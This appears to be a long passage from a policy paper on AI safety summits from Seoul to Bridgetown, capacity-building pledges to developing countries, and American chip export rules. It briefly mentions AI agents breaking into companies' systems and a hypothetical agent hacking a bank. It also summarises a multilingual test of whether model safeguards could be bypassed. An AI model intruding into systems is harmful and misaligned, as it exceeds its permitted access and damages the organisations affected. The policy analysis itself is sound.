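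Companies made the most specific promises at Seoul, and they asked nothing of developing countries in exchange. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set its own thresholds for severe risk, publish its plan for staying below them, and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model it could not make safe enough. ITPro's *UK to host AI Safety Summit in San Francisco* describes a follow-up meeting in November 2024 where developers were to explain how they would carry out the promises.

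About 60 countries and organisations, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa, signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. The statement dealt mainly with access to AI, digital divides, openness, jobs and energy use. On frontier safety it did little more than recall the earlier summits and their voluntary commitments, and it omitted the thresholds that ministers had planned to bring to Paris. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

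### New Delhi

The fourth summit, in February 2026, was the first in the global South and the largest so far. According to the South Centre, more than half a million people attended in person, and 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact by March.

One of the declaration's seven themes, "secure and trusted AI", is about safety. The others are access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient AI systems. The signatories also "took note" of several separate documents, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledged the texts without adopting them.

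One of these documents, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, is meant to widen access to the basic resources that AI needs. It is the closest any of the four summits came to a benefit-sharing agreement, but it is a poor basis for a trade because countries can qualify without accepting a safety rule, and no provider has promised to deliver a particular amount. Another document sets out a Trusted AI Commons, which would collect tools, benchmarks and good practices in one place. This too would be a gift, since a regulator in Ghana, for example, could take a test from the collection without agreeing to use it.

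In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, frontier developers and Indian AI companies promised to help build a better understanding of how people use AI, so that policymakers have data. They also promised to strengthen evaluations in more languages and local settings. Companies would report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which developers voluntarily describe their practices.

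Neither commitment sets a threshold or requires incident reports, and in the South Centre's account neither do the declaration or the charter. A company could publish figures on how many Kenyans ask its model for farming advice without reporting that an agent had broken into a Kenyan company's server. Multilingual evaluation is more useful for safety, since safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data, but its relevance to frontier risk depends on what the companies test. Checking that a model gives correct medical advice in Telugu is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether someone can get instructions for a pathogen by asking in Telugu. At Seoul, companies had promised that they might withhold a model altogether, while two years later they promised to learn more about their users.

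Still, language testing was something developing countries wanted, and the companies agreed to it without asking those countries for anything.

At a session of the New Delhi summit, Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House called global consensus on governing AI a "no-go" in the current climate, according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026). She thought smaller coalitions could agree on particular issues and then expand through multilateral bodies, and she named the collection of anonymised usage data as a promising example. She expected appeals to sovereignty and strategic autonomy to draw countries in. For instance, countries short of resources might pool their compute and align some of their rules at the same time.

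This differs from the proposals described earlier because the members would supply the benefit to each other. No outside provider could cut off the compute to punish a member, although the other members might. But countries with few chips don't gain much by pooling them. Rajesh Nambiar, who heads India's software industry association, told the same session that high-performance compute was scarce and expensive for emerging economies, even after adjusting for local prices. He suggested consortia of governments and companies, shared clusters and cloud credits, which would again involve an outside provider.

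### The smaller coalitions of autumn 2026

Two texts from autumn 2026 contain much more on frontier safety. Norway and Finland led the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which was published on 21 September and is less than a page long. The leaders who signed it wanted companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

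Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. Five of the 20 were middle-income countries: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. The only benefits in the text are a statement that countries in every region should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, and a general wish not to widen the gap in access to AI. The text offers no chips, money or subsidised models.

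France hosted the second group on 9 November. The group's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and put testing tools in a shared public repository. Developers promised ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The signatories also want to classify incidents the same way and share timely information about serious ones.

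Nine governments signed that day, with nine companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Sierra Leone, one of the poorest countries in the world, was the only developing country among them. The promised repository could help its government by giving a small regulator test results it could never produce itself. But the repository would be public, so Sierra Leone would have had access to it without signing.

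The wording is weaker than the list of topics suggests. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate", and the signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French AI safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak.

### Whether more signatures meant weaker rules

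| Text | Signatories | Developing countries | Frontier safety content | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 10 | Testing by developers, shared research | General hope of capacity-building |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | Cooperation on safety science | Inclusivity as a goal |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 9 | Plan to define severe-risk thresholds | General aims on inclusion |
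| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | More than a dozen | Mention of earlier commitments | Access and narrower digital divides as goals |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 92 countries | Dozens | One theme of seven; no thresholds or incident reports | Charter on access to AI resources |
| Norwegian-Finnish call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | 5 | Mandatory testing, incident reports, thresholds | Access to expertise and evaluation |
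| Paris, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies at launch | 1 | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms, incident sharing | Public repository of tests |

The two texts with the most signatories have the least on frontier safety. But the details don't fit well with the idea that developing countries joined and diluted the rules, or that hosts had to offer a weaker text to get them to sign.

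Seoul is the best counterexample, because the same host produced two texts in two days. No developing country backed the leaders' declaration, but nine backed the ministers' statement, which went further on thresholds.

The order of events also suggests a different explanation, because the agenda had moved before the longer list of signatories existed and before the American government changed in January 2025. In 2024, months before anyone signed the Paris statement, ITPro reported that the French summit would concentrate on openness, governance, workplaces and culture. In French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'*, Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy, presented the summit as a way to bridge the digital divide, although she also wanted to do everything possible to reduce the risks. The refusals to sign in Paris came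 from two rich countries, one of which wanted more on security.

One version of the causal claim could still be true. France and India may have broadened the agenda because they wanted more countries to come, in which case the wish for a wide summit weakened the safety content even if no developing country asked for that. The dates are consistent with this, but also with simpler explanations. Each summit had a different host with different interests, and India would probably have put access to AI first no matter how many countries attended. The stronger texts of autumn 2026 also followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

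South Africa and Kenya have signed both weak and strong texts. Both signed the weak Paris statement in 2025 and the 2026 call for mandatory testing, and Kenya had also signed at Bletchley and Seoul. A strong safety text does not seem to have been an obstacle for either government.

Larger developing countries may be different. Of the ten that signed at Bletchley, only Kenya and Türkiye were among the first signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria were missing. They may have been slow, or the organisers may not have asked them, and another dozen states had signed by 20 November. But India and Brazil have a larger AI industry to protect than Kenya does, and Dennis and colleagues expected such states to avoid agreements that could hold that industry back. If that explains their absence, an offer of benefits matters most for a handful of large countries,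 which could also demand the most in return.

The table shows little sign of a trade. If governments had traded benefits for safety commitments, the texts with the most generous benefits should also contain the most demanding safety duties. Instead, the texts that are strong on safety offer little beyond tests and expertise, and the New Delhi charter on access contains no safety duty. Summit hosts seem to have chosen which subject to put first, and the countries that cared about that subject signed.

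### Kenya and the network of safety institutes

The Seoul summit also produced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links public bodies that test AI models or study their risks. Bay News 9's *Biden administration set to host global summit on AI safety in November* (2024) describes plans for the network's first meeting that month in San Francisco. GZERO Media's *National safety institutes assemble* lists the members at the time: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only African member and the only developing country. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

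Kenya's contribution is clearest in a joint test that Singapore led in 2025. Nine members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass safeguards. People and AI models graded the answers. The testers found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and that the reliability of the automated graders also varied by language.

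This was a kind of exchange, though nobody had to impose a condition. Kenyan participants could judge whether an answer in Kiswahili was harmful, which a British laboratory would struggle to do. In return, Kenya helped choose the methods and learned how safe the models were for its own people. Neither side had much reason to back out, because neither could have got the result without cooperating.

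The test was narrow, however. A model that refuses to help a burglar in Kiswahili might still help someone attack a power grid, and testing for that takes specialists and secure facilities that Kenya would probably have to borrow. With only one developing-country member, it is also hard to tell whether others would join on the same terms. Rwanda or Bangladesh would first need a team to send. Paying for one would be among the cheaper forms of benefit sharing, and the benefit could not easily be diverted to building a frontier model.

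Kenya had also received a much larger offer in May 2024, when Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for the country in the same week as the Seoul summit. The timing is weak evidence of a bargain, because Kenya was dealing with the same partners on many subjects at once. The announcement accompanied President Ruto's state visit to Washington, and both companies had commercial reasons to make it.

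### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The summit is the best test so far of the claim that developing countries must be given benefits before they will want safety rules, because a small G77 state chose safety as the subject. However, the World Bank classifies Barbados as a high-income country, so it represents poorer countries such as Malawi or Bangladesh only imperfectly.

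The UN expected about 150 participants at the Bridgetown summit, some of them online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, AI executives, heads of safety institutes, members of the UN's scientific panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers excluded military uses of AI and planned no negotiated text, so no government had to vote or sign.

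At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and "support so that every country can put them into practice". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and urged governments to finish the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for it.

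The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, in which participants urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

The explicit link between safety and capacity was therefore about countries' ability to carry out safety measures. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, explained that many countries cannot test models built elsewhere or prepare for cyberattacks and other incidents. He cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. There are about two dozen low-income countries, so most must have no team. A rule requiring every government to report AI incidents within a day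 would have little effect in those countries until someone paid for the staff.

The regional chip pools are harder to justify on these grounds. A country needs some compute to test models, but a pool that also trains local models and runs public services is a benefit in its own right. Nobody at Bridgetown appears to have proposed withholding access to the pools from countries that reject the framework.

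Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted to impose conditions on the sellers of AI. She agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that Barbados needed a "kill switch" so the government could shut off a company's models in an emergency. The kill switch, she said, "has to be a condition of the sale". The usual worry about benefit sharing is the reverse, that a provider hosting a model can cut off a ministry.

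A country with fewer than 300,000 people has little power to insist on this alone, since a company would lose little by refusing to sell there. Caribbean states buying together would have more power. A kill switch would also not stop an agent that attacked the bank from a server in another country, so who pays matters separately.

In a video message, President Macron argued that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris text, which by then had 18 government signatories and 11 from AI companies. His condition is close to the penalty in the Trager plan, and its effect on poor countries would depend on whom it excluded. Excluding companies that had not signed would not harm Sierra Leone and might protect it, but excluding products from countries that had not signed could hurt software exporters, as Trager's broad import ban would.

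Other responses in the first days were friendly but committed the speakers to little. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish call, and her ministry wanted more attention given to sharing AI's benefits evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, conceded that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but wanted it to spread faster in the global South, where Microsoft sells it.

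Bridgetown and the September call are good evidence against the strong version of the payment claim. Mottley asked for liability and shutdown powers because she thought Barbados needed them, and five middle-income governments endorsed mandatory testing without being offered compute or money. But a government gives up almost nothing by endorsing a call (c in the joining condition is close to zero), so it will sign if it expects any safety gain at all. These signatures therefore cannot show how large a benefit it would want if c became substantial.

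Gill stressed that the proposed framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure. That keeps c low, but it puts off the harder test of a rule that a finance minister has to budget for, such as a permanent incident team or inspections of a new data centre that the government had hoped to attract. Paying for the team would only reimburse the government, which might still want something more before it agreed to the inspections, because investors could choose a neighbouring country that had none.

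## How far capacity-building pledges have been delivered

Governments, companies and foundations had promised to invest in AI capacity in the global South long before participants at Bridgetown asked for more. Their record on those promises is the best available evidence on p, the chance that a provider delivers. A country deciding what to give up for an offer should care about p at least as much as the size of the offer.

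A provider usually announces a sum, later commits it in a budget or signed agreement, and later still pays it. Press releases mostly cover the announcement, and for most AI pledges the amount paid is unknown.

### The Global Fund for AI

The UN advisory body that recommended the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue also proposed a global fund in its final report of September 2024 (GZERO Media, *The UN unveils plan for AI*). The fund would spend public and private donations on countries with few resources for AI, to "put a floor under the AI divide". In the Global Digital Compact that month, governments only asked Guterres to suggest voluntary financing options.

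The United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), published in July 2025, sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity.

| Tier | Name | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | No AI strategy or no plan for carrying it out, unreliable power and internet, few usable datasets |
| 1 | AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or ministries, pilots in health, education or farming |
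| 2 | AI ready | A national data centre or computing cluster, growing private activity |
| 3 | AI-enabled | Wide use of AI, access to advanced cloud systems, a skilled workforce |
| 4 | AI developers | Companies and institutions that train large models |

The fund would mainly help tier 0 countries reach what Guterres called a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This means basic levels of skills, compute, data and models, plus a national AI strategy and international collaboration. With it, a country could try out AI in public services, write rules for industry, and contribute usefully to talks on AI standards. Many countries are far from this. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

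Guterres suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, which could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. He did not say how many countries. If the money were split evenly among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $11 million to $33 million.

He chose the lowest tiers because private investors and lenders mostly avoid them. In the joining condition, λ is small for these countries, so they could get little of the assistance otherwise. But they also have the fewest chips and data centres to inspect, so a provider buying help with frontier safety would rather pay Indonesia or Brazil, which can already raise some money elsewhere.

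The General Assembly was to consider the options at its 79th session, which ended in September 2025. The United Nations page that tracks the Compact lists one milestone for this promise, the submission of Guterres's report, and marks it completed. Later in 2025, in remarks published by the United Nations, Guterres said he would soon begin consultations with governments and potential funders.

In December 2025 the Assembly finished a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, an older UN process on digital development. The G77 wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, while the EU and others wanted to stay in line with the Compact, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). The outcome was closer to the EU's position, and the G77 got two studies instead of the commitments it wanted. Governments invited the International Telecommunication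 Union, a UN agency, to set up an internal task force on gaps in digital finance, which will report in 2027 (ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*). They also asked UN agencies to map existing capacity-building programmes (CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*).

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres announced a $3 billion target for the fund and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue (UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026)), which is true only of the few companies with sales above $300 billion. In July he told the Geneva Dialogue that he would "shortly submit" his recommendations on the fund to the Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. Eleven days later, in Shanghai, he had still not submitted them, according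 to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In November, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) listed the fund among the initiatives that the next Secretary-General will have to build on.

As of early December 2026 there is no public sign that the Assembly has decided to create the fund or that any donor has paid into it, more than two years after the advisory body proposed it.

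The UN's network of AI capacity-building centres has moved faster. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July 2026. The network builds on existing initiatives, so nominating a centre requires little from a government.

Commitments to a smaller UN fund give some idea of what donors are willing to pay. The Digital Cooperation Fund, launched in 2023, finances work on AI governance, digital public infrastructure and other digital topics. By March 2026 governments and foundations had committed a total of $8.6 million to it, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). This is about a 350th of the $3 billion target, and only one of the listed commitments came after October 2024. The comparison is a little unfair, because the smaller fund pays for meetings, guidance and travel, and donors might give more for classrooms and computers.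 But it suggests that raising $3 billion would require a different kind of donor or a different way of collecting money.

### Ways of raising the money

Guterres proposed several ways, and they differ in how far a recipient could rely on them.

One proposal is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would need $6 trillion of transactions at 0.05%, or $30 trillion at 0.01%. Guterres modeled the proposal on a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. At that rate, about $130 million a year, raising $3 billion would take about 23 years. The platforms' contributions would also be voluntary, so a company could stop giving at any time.

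Bonds would be more reliable. Under the vaccine scheme that Guterres described, donor governments sign legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and the proceeds go straight to Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccination in poor countries. The donors' payments then repay the investors. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

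Bonds repaid from legally binding donor pledges remove much of the risk that donors default. The recipient gets the money early, and a new government in a donor country cannot drop the programme without breaking a legal obligation. Guterres thought such bonds would suit data centres. The buildings and power lines would probably last until donors finished paying for them, but the chips would be obsolete years earlier.

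A third option is to cancel debt if the debtor spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity. A government that no longer has to make a repayment already holds the money, so delivery is nearly certain for whatever the creditor has cancelled. The risk moves to the creditor, who has to check that the spending happened. Guterres suggested milestones such as a minimum amount of compute, a number of trained professionals or a finished national strategy. He did not propose a safety duty, but a creditor could add one, such as having a working incident team.

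He also suggested paying grants in stages when countries reach agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries, which is good evidence that developing countries will accept conditions on money when it arrives. But its targets are health results that recipients want anyway, whereas data-centre inspections may mainly benefit others.

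### What $3 billion would buy

Chip prices vary by model and buyer, so this comparison assumes round figures of $50,000 to buy an advanced AI chip, including its share of the server, network and building, or $2.50 an hour to rent one.

If the fund spent its entire $3 billion on chips, it could buy 60,000, with nothing left for electricity or staff. That would be enough chips for 30 data centres the size of the hypothetical 2,000-chip one discussed earlier. The fund could instead rent about 34,000 chips continuously for four years.

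If 60,000 chips were shared equally among the 92 vulnerable countries, each would get about 650. But the fund also has to pay for skills, data and models. If a quarter of the money went to compute, each country would get about 160 chips, enough to adapt existing models and run some public services.

How donors divide the chips also matters for safety. On the same assumptions as for the imaginary data centre, a country with 650 chips would need about 12 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, while one site with all 60,000 would need 48 days. The regional pools that participants suggested at Bridgetown would be in between, so a large pool might need safety rules.

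In Geneva, Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure was nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. The $3 billion fund, which he wants to spend over several years, would equal about 0.6% of that one year's private investment if fully paid. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly servers and data centres, or $3 billion about every 12 days.

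The fund could not make its recipients independent of foreign providers, but it could pay for people. A ten-person team in each of the 92 countries to test AI systems and handle incidents would cost $92 million a year, assuming $100,000 per person including equipment. Over four years that comes to $368 million, about 12% of the fund's target. These teams seem to be both the most useful part of capacity-building for safety and one of the cheapest.

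### Pledges outside the UN

In September 2024 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, announced the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Together they promised more than $100 million for access to models and compute credits, technical training and local datasets. In January 2025 the new Trump administration froze most foreign aid for a review, and by July it had closed USAID, the main aid agency, and moved the remaining programmes into the State Department. It has since focused on selling American AI systems abroad.

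How much of the $100 million reached recipients is unknown. A recipient that had planned around the American government's share could have done nothing to keep it, and the effective δ in the delivery condition is meant to capture this kind of break. The companies' share was more likely to survive, because companies can gain paying customers by giving out free credits.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, France and a group of foundations and companies launched Current AI, which funds public-interest AI such as open datasets and tools. It started with $400 million and aimed to reach $2.5 billion over five years. Because it has several backers, it depends less on one country's election than the American partnership did. It is not specifically for developing countries, however, and the amount it has paid out is unknown.

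Italy and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) opened the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome in June 2025. Italy had promoted it during its 2024 G7 presidency. The hub helps African start-ups and institutions find compute, expertise and partners. Its budget is not known, but would be a poor measure of its value, which depends on what those partners provide.

Britain and Canada have a longer record. In 2020, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Sweden's aid agency started a C$20 million programme on AI for development in Africa, which paid for research labs in Tanzania and Burkina Faso. On the first day of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain announced an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the Gates Foundation, the United States and African partners, including £38 million of its own. Countries could benefit without signing the Bletchley Declaration. Small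 grants through an established research funder are probably the most reliable type of pledge, but also the least likely to persuade a government to accept inspections.

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI promised $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

The African sums are much larger and less certain. Governments at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion fund, twenty times the UN target, from public, private and philanthropic money. Guterres reviewed this and other recent announcements in A/79/966 and warned that many details were preliminary and several had no clear source of funding. He added that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from any of the recent announcements.

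The African Development Bank and UNDP began implementing their AI 10 Billion initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries, according to Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026). The initiative aims to "mobilise" money, which in development finance usually means that the sponsors count other investors' contributions as well as their own spending.

In September 2024 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China would hold ten AI workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. China had held a first workshop in Shanghai earlier that month, but it is unknown how many of the ten took place. A pledge to hold a set number of workshops is easier to check than a pledge of money. China can also run them through its own universities and ministries without outside funding, but a short seminar cannot give a country a testing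 team.

| Provider | Date | Amount announced | What was promised | Conditions on recipients | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, Global Fund for AI | February 2026 | $3 billion target | Skills, data, affordable compute | Capacity milestones (proposed) | None known | None known |
| UN, Digital Cooperation Fund | Since 2023 | No headline sum | UN projects on AI governance and other digital topics | None known | $8.6 million | Unknown |
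| United States and eight companies | September 2024 | Over $100 million | Model access, compute credits, training, datasets | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Current AI | February 2025 | $2.5 billion over five years | Open datasets and tools | None known | $400 million | Unknown |
| Italy and UNDP, AI Hub | June 2025 | Unknown | Compute, expertise and partners for African start-ups | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
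| Canada and Sweden | 2020 | C$20 million | African AI research | None known | C$20 million | Unknown |
| Britain, Canada, Gates Foundation and others | November 2023 | £80 million | Safe and responsible AI projects, starting in Africa | None known | £38 million from Britain | Unknown |
| Gates Foundation and OpenAI | January 2026 | $50 million | AI in 1,000 clinics | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
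| Kigali summit governments | April 2025 | $60 billion | AI development across Africa | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| African Development Bank and UNDP | October 2026 (implementation) | Billions of dollars, to be mobilised | AI investment in five countries first | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| China | September 2024 | No sum | Ten workshops and seminars | None known | Not applicable | Number held unknown |

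The amounts in the third column cover different periods and mix targets with money in hand, so their total of more than $65 billion means almost nothing.

### Why announced sums mislead

Suppose a provider announces $100 million of AI support over five years. Of this, $40 million is investment by companies that expect a profit. Another $20 million is for a health-records project that the provider had already approved and has relabelled as AI. A further $20 million is cloud credits, half of which expire unused. The remaining $20 million is new grants. The grants and the used credits give recipients $30 million of new support, or $6 million a year. A government weighing this offer should use $30 million, not $100 million, for B in the joining condition before multiplying by p.

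Company investment can be very useful, but the company wants a return and would often have invested anyway. China's pledge at its September 2024 summit with African leaders separated investment from assistance unusually clearly. It totalled 360 billion yuan over three years for all kinds of projects, made up of 210 billion in credit, at least 70 billion in investment by Chinese companies, and 80 billion (22%) in assistance.

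Multi-year totals make a pledge look large beside yearly budgets. Spread over five years, Current AI's fundraising target is $500 million a year, and the $400 million it started with is $80 million a year.

Joint pledges invite double counting. If Britain and Canada each reported the full £80 million collaboration, a careless reader would count £160 million.

Relabelled aid is harder to spot than an unpaid pledge because the money does fund a real project. The test is whether total support rises. If a donor spends $50 million a year on digital projects both before and after its AI announcement, recipients as a group have gained no additional funding. Donors and recipients have argued for years over the same issue in climate finance, which also arrived late.

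Credits need separate treatment because they are worth different amounts to the provider and the recipient. Providers usually count them at list price. If a company gives a university $1 million of credits and its own cost is 30% of the list price, the gift costs the company at most $300,000. The university can spend the credits only with that company, and after two years the university's software may be hard to move elsewhere. The provider's promise is easier to keep because credits cost it less than their list price, but they add to the dependence that worried critics of hosted access. Guterres's report includes a similar arrangement, in which companies would supply services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and talent.

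Counts of countries can mislead too. The Digital Cooperation Fund reports that 25 countries are implementing its safeguards for digital public infrastructure or have asked for support, but only nine of them are implementing the safeguards. Some texts name no amount. Signatories of the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from COP31, the 2026 UN climate conference, recognise that developing countries need finance, compute and skills to use AI for climate action, but affirm that the pledge's aims "create no new obligations".

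### Pledges and frontier safety rules

The public terms of the pledges in the table did not require any country to adopt frontier evaluations, thresholds or incident reporting. The closest wording to such a requirement is in A/79/966, where Guterres wanted donated services to follow recipients' national strategies and "shared normative commitments", a phrase he did not define. Governments could take it to mean human rights, frontier safety or very little, and the G77 would probably resist any interpretation that excluded some of its members.

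Providers attached no conditions to these promises, so they had other reasons to make them, such as goodwill, influence or new customers. Developing countries can therefore get some training and compute without signing anything, which weakens a later conditional offer of the same things. This effect is probably still small because so little of the promised money has been confirmed as paid.

The delivery record is much weaker evidence of how recipients would respond to a condition, because these pledges came with none. Recipients did accept the health fund's targets, which suggests that they do not reject conditions on principle.

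The record may also understate how reliable providers would be in a real exchange. A provider that announces a gift gets most of the credit that day, and recipients have nothing to withhold if the money is late. In the delivery condition, v is close to zero after the announcement, so the theory predicts slow payment. A provider that received incident reports or inspection access every year could lose them if it stopped paying.

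Recipients have little reason to give providers the benefit of the doubt. A digital minister in Accra or Dhaka who hears a new offer in 2027 will remember the American partnership of 2024 and a UN fund whose start was repeatedly delayed. If the offer comes with a safety rule that costs money to follow, the minister could reasonably ask for the first payment before the law is passed.

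## Conditional AI deals already made by the United States, China and AI companies

Conditions are common in deals over AI chips, cloud services and models, though they were rare in the aid pledges. Providers have asked for purchases, investment, checks on where chips end up, and political support. Judging by the public terms, no provider has required a recipient to test frontier models, respect a capability threshold or report AI incidents.

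### American chip licences

The United States has the most leverage because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to export advanced AI chips, including those that foreign factories make with American technology.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States came to trading compute for safety. Countries and companies that accepted certain "safety and security mitigations" would have had access to the most advanced American models and large chip clusters, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule mainly aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors, so the mitigations probably focused more on guarding chips and model files than on testing models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security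 announced on 13 May that it would not enforce it, so it is unknown whether developing countries would have accepted the terms.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States, such as an American cloud company building a data centre in Jakarta, are exempt if the exporter reports them.

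The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent a lot of compute to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If each chip in the imaginary 2,000-chip data centre performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, each counts for 16,000 units, and the operator could rent up to 750 chips to Chinese companies without a licence.

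This is a compute threshold with customer checks, much like those in the Trager and Belfield plans, and the United States applies it to data centres in other countries. Whether a customer triggers it depends on where the customer is headquartered. A Chinese company using 800 chips to forecast the weather would trigger it, but a Peruvian company using all 2,000 to train a model with dangerous skills would not. BIS justifies the rule partly by the danger that AI will help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which frontier safety rules also target, but it does not require anyone to test a model.

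Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. The United States is already threatening the kind of trade penalty that Trager and colleagues proposed, though for a different offence. But leverage has not guaranteed compliance. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company, Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have reached China.

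American policy has also changed often.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issues the diffusion rule, with limits on chips and model weights worldwide |
| May 2025 | Drops the rule and signs an AI framework with the United Arab Emirates |
| October 2025 | Clears Nvidia chip sales to the Emirates |
| January 2026 | Eases its review of certain chip sales to China |
| 31 May 2026 | Says Chinese-owned companies need licences wherever they are located |
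| 12 June 2026 | Bars foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models |
| 10 July 2026 | Lets the Emirati government and approved companies buy chips without licences |
| 14 July 2026 | Tells Congress it no longer plans to replace the diffusion rule |
| 16 November 2026 | Requires licences for five more countries |

A Malaysian company planning a data centre would have expected limits in January 2025, none from that May, and a licence requirement from November 2026. Some of these changes had little to do with the buyers. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the November rule to criticism of the Commerce Department over smuggling, and notes that President Trump, who left for China that day, often threatens China over technology before meeting its leaders. The same politics could affect a safety condition attached to chip licences.

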